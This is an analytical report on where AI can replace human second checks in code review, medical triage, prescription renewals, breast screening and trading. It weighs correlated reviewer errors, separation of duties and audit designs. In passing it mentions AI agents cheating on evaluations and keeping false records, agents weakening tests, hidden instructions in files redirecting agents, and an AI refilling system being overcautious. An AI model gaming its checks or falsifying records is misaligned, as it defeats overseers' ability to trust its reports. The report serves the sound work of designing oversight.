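
The insider row depends on who controls the AI. Someone who tells an AI agent to write a change and then approves it has acted alone, even if the record shows two names.

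### When two reviewers miss the same bug

A second reviewer helps only with bugs that the first one misses. Suppose that each reviewer misses a share *p* of all bugs. The share that both miss is:

*both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)*

Here *r* is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if they miss bugs independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from similar blind spots.

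Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bugs. Out of 1,000 bugs, the first reviewer lets 200 through. An independent second reviewer would catch 160 of those, leaving 40. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, the second would catch only 80, leaving 120, and an identical reviewer would catch none. At *r* = 0.5, the company would do better with a single reviewer who misses 10%, because only 100 bugs would get through.

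Correlated errors are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases. A company can measure them by giving the second reviewer the bugs that the first missed. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of all bugs and their errors have correlation *r*, the second should miss *p + r(1 − p)* of these, or 60% when *p* is 20% and *r* is 0.5.

*The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly looked back at the bugs behind past incidents and found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. It would have missed the other two thirds, which earlier checks had also missed. That implies a correlation between the old and new reviewers' misses of about 0.58 if each misses 20% of all bugs, but only 0.33 if each misses half.

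Vaughan concludes that the remaining two thirds needed human judgement. That doesn't follow, because the people at Anthropic had presumably missed those bugs as well. The finding is a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but it leaves out all the bugs that people caught, so it is little help in deciding whether to remove the human reviewer.

### How similar AI models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

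The 60% reported by Kim and colleagues is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. It is not the *r* in the formula, which depends on how often two models fail on the same question. But shared wrong answers matter in code review too. Suppose a shop asks for free delivery on orders "over £100", and the AI that writes the code includes orders of exactly £100. A reviewer that reads the request differently will query this, but one that misreads it in the same way will miss the mistake.

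Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers. The markers overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, which is another reason to use a reviewer from a different company. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are old, but if that pattern has continued, today's best models may be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

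Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, with five planted errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so none of these arrangements would be safe as the only check on a hospital's software.

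Starting a new conversation, a simpler way to get a second opinion, made hardly any difference in Song's experiment, even though the model could no longer see how it had arrived at the code. On a score that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, Claude got 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the old one, a difference that could be due to chance.

A reviewer may also have nothing to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without a specification (a separate statement of what the program should do), an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself. The code alone can't show that the shop wanted to charge for delivery on £100 orders. Song's results don't clearly support giving reviewers more information, since the two weaker outside models scored slightly higher without the original request. But some of the planted errors were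 contradictions within the work, which a reviewer can spot without knowing what the customer wanted.

More reviewers also mean more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often, or defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that over several rounds of review, models sometimes kept reporting a bug after the author had fixed it and lost track of others that were still there. A programmer who has dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss a report of a real bug.

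### What the rules require

Companies that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Under requirement 6.2.3, they must review their custom software for security holes before release, either manually or automatically. If the review is manual, the reviewer must know about secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the change, according to WithPCI's page on requirement 6.2.3.1. The approver can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, as The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains.

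These conditions apply only if the company reviews its code manually. A company that replaced its reviewers with AI could call the new process automated and argue that it no longer needed a separate reviewer or a manager's approval, though an assessor might disagree. The stated aim is a review that nobody can bypass and that finds vulnerabilities effectively, and a company should be able to show that its AI review achieves both.

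The standard also separates reviewers from "the originating code author". When an AI writes the code, a literal reading would let the person who instructed it review the result. That person would then be in charge of both writing and review, so it would be safer to treat them as the author.

Many companies apply a broader principle called separation of duties, under which nobody controls every step of a risky process. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, requires companies to separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach live systems. Mistakes can also happen during deployment, as when an unchecked release nearly ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. A company might use separate AI agents to write, review and release code, but an employee who can rewrite all three agents' instructions still controls every step.

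SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard that helps customers judge how far to trust a program's source code. Level 2 requires a tamper-resistant record of who made each change and when. Level 4 requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change in the protected parts of a project. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human and lists better code and resistance to insider threats as the benefits of requiring two.

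An AI's approval therefore doesn't count towards Level 4. If a programmer uploads AI-written code, one other person has to approve it, but if an AI agent uploads the code itself, two people have to approve it.

A company may let a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates the outside libraries a program uses, skip the two-person rule if no one person can influence its identity or its code. An agent built on a large language model fits this exception poorly, because a person who cannot change the agent's code alone can still change its behaviour by writing its instructions or by hiding instructions in a file it will read.

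### Where companies have drawn the line

GitHub, a website where many companies store and review their code, has an AI assistant called Copilot. If somebody asks Copilot to write a change, their own approval doesn't count towards the number of approvals the project requires, so GitHub effectively treats them as an author. This is a sensible way to keep the two-person rule, because it prevents an employee from having Copilot write a change and then acting as its second reviewer.

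GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) describes a setting that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The setting is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, so a company could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to its login system. If the author changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

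A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub's September announcement lists no exception for bot-written changes. A project that requires one approval and turns on both features should check whether an employee could have Copilot both write a change and approve it. That might be fine for a spelling correction, but it would remove the protection against a dishonest employee.

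Some organisations still leave approval to people. Britain's Ministry of Justice, for example, tells developers in its guidance that Copilot's comments are advisory and do not replace the existing approval process.

#### OpenAI

A team at OpenAI has gone much further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. In five months, the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 pull requests. People could review the changes but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own work, asked other agents to review it, and kept making corrections until those agents approved the changes.

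The team replaced part of human review with fixed checks. Programs called linters enforced rules about how the parts of the product could connect, and their error messages included instructions for Codex to fix each violation. Human programmers would have found some of these rules fussy and annoying, but Codex could follow them.

The team also let changes through with few compulsory checks, reasoning that mistakes were easy to fix later and that waiting would hold up too much work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code. The harm a mistake can do matters at least as much as the amount of code. A patient who gets the wrong dose can't wait for the next version, but this product was an early version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and a few outside testers, who could presumably put up with a broken button until the next day.

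Removing human review had drawbacks even there. Codex copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down their standards and had Codex check regularly for violations. Lopopolo adds that nobody yet knows how well a program built entirely by agents will hold together over several years.

Elsewhere at OpenAI, an AI reviewer reads every pull request, because the company doesn't assume that code-writing systems are trustworthy or correct. Adding an AI reviewer is easier to justify than making human review optional.

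#### Anthropic

Claude writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's share filing (covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). People struggle to read it all. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that each engineer's code output had tripled in a year and that many changes were only being skimmed. The company now has a team of AI agents review nearly every pull request.

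Reviewers will probably find it harder to read everything they approve. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. A rule that a person must approve each change can stay in force long after people have stopped reading the changes, and the approval record will look the same as when they did.

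The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer expects anyone to understand the whole program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One of the team's changes went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Few people would have the patience for that many rounds, but people don't learn the code from reviews that run while they are asleep.

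Anthropic is more cautious in its guidance for customers, telling companies that use its AI reviewer to also require approval from a "code owner", someone responsible for that part of the program. This requirement keeps some protection against insiders, provided the owner didn't also instruct the AI, and gives at least one person a reason to know what changed.

#### Amazon

In March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on any change made with AI. The Decoder called this a new requirement, separate from Amazon's normal code reviews. Amazon says that it introduced no such rule, that AI-written code caused none of the failures, and that only one of them involved an AI tool.

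There is some evidence that Amazon tightened its checks in other ways. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an internal note, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* (Legal Insurrection, 2026), relaying a Business Insider report, describes the measures as temporary and puts the number of affected systems at about 335.

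Stricter checks on critical systems make more sense than stricter checks on everyone who uses AI. A bug in the checkout stops customers from paying, no matter who wrote the code, and a rule about AI use would depend on engineers admitting that they had used it. Senior engineers also have limited time and would probably start skimming if they had to approve every AI-assisted change.

In the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an out-of-date internal wiki. A colleague who knew the system might have spotted the error, so it helps when review spreads knowledge. Companies that replace this knowledge with documents have to keep the documents current. Lopopolo's team checks its documents with linters and uses an agent to look for outdated ones. This is a reasonable start, but an agent can recognise an outdated instruction only if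 something it can read contradicts it.

Amazon's cloud division had already promised "mandatory peer review for production access" after an earlier incident with an AI agent. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. If an AI counts, the rule may add much less protection than it seems to.

### Tests and proofs as substitutes

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Neither fatigue nor a persuasive explanation of bad code can change the outcome. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. If the same AI writes the delivery code and its test, it may misread "over £100" the same way both times, and the test will pass.

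In Lopopolo's experiment, Codex wrote the product, the tests and the settings that controlled which tests ran. This saves time, but it gives Codex control over both the work and the check. OpenAI's agents cheated on their own evaluations in July 2026, so it would be risky to assume that a coding agent will never weaken a test it cannot pass. A company could let AI approve changes to ordinary code but require a person to approve any change to the tests. GitHub's file settings should make this easy.

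*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input to a program instead of a sample. Until recently, it was too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a project with a company called Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

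The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or nearly 1.5 million per library. Nobody will read them, and nobody has to, because a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it therefore doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have such a proof than have people review AI-written code.

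This argument is strong where a proof exists. The proof checker isn't trained on the same text as the AI and doesn't share its blind spots, so the worry about correlated errors mostly disappears. For the bugs the proof rules out, a human reviewer adds almost nothing.

However, a proof rules out only the failures it covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs, which feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that these programs finish without crashing, corrupting memory or failing their built-in checks. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library could still fail when an application uses it in a way that the test program does not.

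A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Banking software that sends every payment to a thief could be proved never to crash, and so could software with a well-written back door. Ruling these out would require a precise statement of what the software should do, including who may log in and where the money should go. That statement is hard to write, and if an AI writes it, the misreading of "over £100" can reappear there. The code could then be proved to match the statement and still charge the wrong customers.

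People can read a specification of a few pages more carefully than a million lines of code, so the specification may be the best place for a second reviewer. A bank with good proofs that its code meets the specification could stop paying reviewers to look for memory errors. But two people should still have to approve any change to the specification, because a dishonest employee who can rewrite it alone could make it allow fraud, without needing to hide anything in the code.

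## Triage: which medical checks covered for clinicians and which protect patients

Hospitals rely on second checks at least as much as software companies do. In an emergency department, a nurse usually triages patients and a doctor examines them later. The dangerous mistake is *under-triage*, rating patients as less urgent than they are. A man whose heart attack looks like heartburn to the nurse may wait for hours. Over-triage, the opposite mistake, does harm by filling the urgent queue with people who could have waited.

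Clinicians make similar decisions outside triage. A radiologist decides which women to call back after a breast scan, and a family doctor decides which patients can have more tablets without an appointment.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | When AI does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on working hours | Tired clinicians | Drop for the AI; keep for the staff who remain |
| Licensing | Incompetent or dishonest clinicians | Rewrite as permission for tested tasks, which the state can withdraw |
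| Second reader or later check | Whatever the first person missed | Keep until a trial shows that a substitute works as well |
| Escalation to a doctor | Cases beyond the first person's ability | Keep, and let patients ask for it too |
| Consent | Care the patient has not agreed to | Keep; add that an AI is involved |
| Audit of missed cases | Mistakes nobody noticed at the time | Keep; repeat for each version of the software |
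| Malpractice cover | Injured patients going without compensation | Keep the cover; rewrite who has to buy it |

Limits on working hours look like the easiest of these checks to drop. American hospitals are not allowed to make doctors in training work more than 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and software doesn't need that limit. But a shift change also brings in someone new, who may reassess the patients still waiting. A hospital whose triage software runs all night should schedule that reassessment separately, because some patients get worse while they wait.

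A medical licence lets a doctor treat almost anything, on the assumption that doctors know when a case is beyond them. It is risky to assume this of software. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, suggests licensing AI after a "digital residency", a period of practice that the state would monitor. Such licensing could work if the licence covered only the tasks in the residency.

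### A better first reader can give a worse result

Suppose 10,000 patients come to an emergency department and 500 of them are emergencies. The number the hospital misses is:

*missed emergencies = emergencies × share the first reader misses × share the later check misses*

Suppose a hospital's triage nurses miss 10% of 500 emergencies, or 50 patients. A later check, perhaps a doctor walking through the waiting room, catches half of those, so 25 go unnoticed. The hospital then buys an AI system that misses only 6%, and drops the later check because the AI is better than the nurses. Now 30 emergencies go unnoticed, five more than before.

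The later check used to uncover 25 triage mistakes for every 10,000 patients. Now that nobody does this check, the hospital could easily conclude that under-triage has disappeared, unless it finds out what happened to the patients it sent home.

Without the doctor's check, the AI would have to miss fewer than 5% of emergencies to beat the old arrangement. With the check, the hospital would miss 15 if the doctor still caught half of the AI's 30 misses. The doctor might catch fewer, because the AI's remaining mistakes may be the hard cases or because people tend to defer to a computer's rating. But the new arrangement would still be better than the old one if the doctor caught six.

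The check takes a lot of doctors' time, since they have to look at around 9,000 patients to find 15. It may be possible to check only the patients the AI is least certain about, though this won't catch cases where it is confidently wrong.

A hospital also needs to know how often the AI over-triages, because software that rated everyone as urgent would never miss an emergency. If the AI wrongly rates 10% of the other 9,500 patients as urgent, 950 people join the 470 real emergencies in the urgent queue, and about two thirds of the people in that queue don't need to be there.

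### How well chatbots triage

Before seeing a nurse, many people now ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and gave each to the chatbot in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's sex or what a relative said about the symptoms.

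The chatbot rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, which have well-known symptoms. But it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, a friend or relative playing down the symptoms often changed the advice, usually to something less urgent.

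That 52% doesn't belong in the example above, because the researchers chose the cases to test the chatbot and real emergencies may be more obvious. OpenAI has also released better models since. Still, the result is a good reason to test a system on emergencies that don't look like emergencies, since that is when patients most need the advice.

Better medical knowledge may not be enough either. Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do. The chatbots on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than people who used whatever they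 normally would at home, such as a search engine.

The models were from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking questions. But part of the problem was that people left out important details or misunderstood the advice. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, even if the patient mentions only a sore arm. This is another unwritten safeguard, and a text chatbot can't provide it. The company could replace some of it with fixed rules, so that certain answers always lead to advice to call an ambulance, even if the model recommends something else or the patient's brother isn't worried.

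### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence is much better for breast screening, because researchers have tested complete workflows that combine people and AI on real patients. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every scan, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but several countries don't have enough radiologists to keep doing this. Most scans show no cancer, so most second readings don't change the result.

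The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,915 women scanned between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to ordinary double reading. For the other half, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software to help spot cancers.

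| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. This is about what we would expect, because *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that around 90% of the scans went to a single reader. For every 100 scans, reading 90 once and 10 twice makes 110 readings, compared with 200 under double reading.

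Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter most for deciding whether to drop the second reader, because the radiologists should have seen some of them. The rates work out at about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a 12% difference that could easily be chance. The true rate with AI could be anywhere from a third lower to almost a fifth higher than without it. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that the AI arrangement was not much worse, and it did.

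The AI group's radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but it leads to pointless treatment if the cancer would never have harmed her. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives an optimistic assessment because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but results from later screening rounds would be more convincing.

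MASAI is good evidence for replacing the second radiologist with this software on the scans it scores from 1 to 9. The trial had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, so it is not evidence for dropping the second radiologist without using the software. A radiologist still read every scan, and two read the riskiest tenth.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI both with and without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The 2% difference was small enough to count as no worse under the trial's rules. But radiologists read the same scans, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone. The review advises against averaging this trial's results with MASAI's because the trials addressed different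 questions.

A software update can also change which scans score 10 and so get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. But both gave a 10 to only about 45% of the interval cancers, so the update helped much less with cancers that people had missed. Software and radiologists may miss some of the same cancers, as two code reviewers can miss the same bug.

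Hospitals can check for this because they keep old scans. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues tested an AI on the last screening scans of 429 women who later had interval cancers (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). Two radiologists decided whether each cancer had been visible and whether the AI had marked the right place. A screening programme could run the same audit on every new version of its AI before switching to it.

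### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah began using AI for a different medical job with much less evidence. Since January 2026, a system made by Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal law allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, but a 2024 Utah law lets officials temporarily waive state rules so that AI companies can test their products.

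Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. Doctronic's system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If everything seems in order, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a doctor.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title.

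| Safeguard | What the agreement does |
|---|---|
| Only licensed people may authorise renewals | Waives it for drugs on an approved list |
| Doctors can face discipline over renewals in their name | Waives it for doctors who rely on the AI and have no direct contact with the patient or other clinicians |
| Telehealth providers must keep medical records and give patients access | Waives it |
| Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws | Keeps them |
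| Injured patients can take legal action | Keeps it |
| Consent | Keeps it; adds notice that the patient is dealing with AI and how to complain |
| Escalation | Keeps it; patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor |
| A doctor's approval of each renewal | Replaces it in three phases |

The AI is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs such as opioids. Patients must also see a doctor, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

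Utah mostly waived rules about who does the job and kept those that protect patients regardless of who does it. Its medical-records waiver is harder to defend. Doctronic has to log its system's decisions, but a log kept by the company is of little use to a patient's next doctor, who may want to know why the patient has been taking the same tablets for a year. The state has since tightened its requirements on health records and continuity of care, according to slides for its medical board.

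Under the agreement, a doctor checks the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review renewals after they reach the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The first phase protects patients well but is a small test. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 500, and each patient had one renewal, doctors would have about a 60% chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 250.

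The second phase is therefore important, but it may have become weaker. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases in that phase. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would turn up two of these dangerous mistakes on average, while reviewing 100 would most likely turn up none.

#### Early results

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved of the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and the reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

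Too much caution is the safer error here, but it can also harm patients, such as someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would probably help some patients, but the system could also approve renewals that it now rightly stops. After any such change, the agreement rates from the first phase would no longer describe the system in use, so the company should repeat at least part of that phase.

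The reviewers also work for Doctronic. They may be honest, but they have the same conflict of interest as inspectors who work for a trucking company. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

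#### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it started. State officials refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason in the first phase, but it won't apply to the phases that worried the board most.

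The doctors' best argument, which the American College of Physicians made to the board, is that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the more specific objection that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. The patient may feel fine and answer every question truthfully even though the drug isn't working.

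According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and a doctor who does that doesn't measure blood pressure either. It is therefore fair to compare the AI with usual practice rather than with an ideal appointment. But the state could easily set a higher standard by requiring a recent reading from a pharmacy or a home monitor before the AI renews this kind of drug.

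Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had set up a joint working group with the medical board. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among four such pilots in Utah. In another of the four, run by Nolla Health, the AI can go beyond renewals and write a patient's first prescription for acne treatment, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

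Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had warned about this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She says that most of Doctronic's drugs are low risk, but that approval for one use of AI quickly leads to others. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello notes that courts haven't yet worked out who is liable in such cases, so a patient might wait a long time to find out what the insurance will pay.

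### A device that can give the all-clear

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally oversees medical devices, including software that makes medical decisions. It has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives see their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

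In 2018, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, became the first device that the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

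Before authorisation, the makers tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. They set the required accuracy in advance and compared the device's results with those of an independent centre specialising in reading eye images. The device detected about 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the rest.

A 13% miss rate would be terrible in an emergency department, but it is easier to accept here because the disease usually develops slowly and the patient should be back in a year to be tested again. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist, so for them the alternative is no test. A clinic that uses the device should keep sending yearly reminders, because doing without a specialist is justified only if patients come back.

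The authorisation also covers only one disease, in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. An eye specialist might notice a tumour in the same photograph, but IDx-DR was not built to look for one. Patients need to know that a clear result doesn't replace a full eye examination.

### When an insurer refuses to pay

Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has barred AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the relevant area may make that decision. Insurers may still use AI to help process requests, and the law doesn't stop them from approving care quickly.

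Software is allowed to tell a patient that her eyes are healthy but not to refuse to pay for her knee scan, and accuracy only partly explains the difference. A refusal overrules the patient's own doctor, who has examined her and asked for the scan. It also saves the insurer money, so the insurer has a reason to choose software that refuses too often. A mistaken refusal can leave the patient without treatment, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer the price of a scan.

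SB 1120 also requires the software to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. This protects patients whose needs differ from the average. Regulators may inspect the software, and insurers must review its performance periodically.

The weak point is the doctor who signs the refusal. In 2023, ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims that a computer had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. A review that short would do little for the patient, so California's regulators should compare the number of refusals each doctor signs with the hours that doctor worked, and send a sample of the refusals to independent doctors who haven't seen the software's recommendation.

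## Trading: limits on the trader and limits on the order

A trading program can make more than a thousand trades in just over a second, so safeguards that depend on a person noticing a mistake are weak in trading, even when a person chose the strategy.

Some of a trading desk's safeguards apply to the trader, and others apply to the order or the market.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | When AI does the trading |
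|---|---|---|
| Compulsory leave | Fraud that the trader has to keep hiding | Rewrite as a daily check against outside records |
| Limits on personal dealing | Traders profiting from what they know about clients' orders | Drop for the AI; keep for staff who can see its orders |
| Exams | Incompetent traders | Rewrite: examine the designers and test the software |
| Recorded calls | Secret deals and disputes about orders | Rewrite: record the AI's instructions and messages |
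| Deferred bonuses | Risks that pay now and go wrong later | Drop for the AI; keep for people who set its targets |
| Pre-trade limits | Orders that are too large, too many or badly priced | Keep |
| Kill switch | A trader or program that has to stop at once | Keep |
| Trading halts | Sudden falls in the whole market | Keep; review the length |
| Duties to clients | Bad prices and unsuitable investments | Keep |

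Many banks make traders take two weeks' leave in a row each year. A trader who hides losses with fake trades usually has to keep entering new ones, so a colleague who takes over for two weeks has a good chance of finding out. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, had taken only four days off the year before.

An AI trader can keep false records, as some of the OpenAI agents did in July 2026. A bank can check for this by comparing the AI's records every day with the exchange's, which the AI cannot edit. This should work better than mandatory leave, which gives the bank only one chance a year to find false records. The people who instruct the AI can also commit fraud, so they should still have to take their two weeks' leave.

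Limits on personal dealing stop traders from buying shares for themselves when they know that a pension fund is about to buy a million. An AI has no account of its own, but the bank that runs it does. If the same agent handles clients' orders and the bank's own investments, the bank could profit from clients' plans without anyone deciding that it should. Separate agents that can't read each other's data would be safer.

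US regulators have already extended the exam requirement to people who design trading algorithms. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the body that oversees American brokers, points to a 2016 rule that makes these designers register and pass the same exam as traders. It is less clear whether the rule covers someone who tells a general-purpose AI model in plain English how to trade.

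Banks hold back part of a trader's bonus for several years so that they can cancel it if the profits don't last. An AI agent that has to maximise this month's profit might also make profits that don't last, for example by selling insurance against a market crash, which earns a little every month until there is a crash. The bank should judge the agent over a longer period and keep deferring the bonuses of the people who set its targets.

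Trading halts protect everyone in the market. In the US, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes, which gives people time to read the news and decide whether to buy. AI systems may need only seconds, but the people who decide whether to switch them off still need the 15 minutes.

### Checking an order before it reaches the market

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010. It requires brokers to limit the risks of sending orders to an exchange. As the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains, the rule also applies when customers trade directly through a broker's connection.

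Suppose a fund's AI agent means to buy 5,000 shares at $20 but adds three zeros to the order. The broker's system has to make several checks:

1. It compares the order's price and size with preset limits. An order for 5 million shares should fail here.
2. It looks for repeated orders. If the agent sent the correct order a thousand times, each one would pass the first check, but the repetition should trigger a block.
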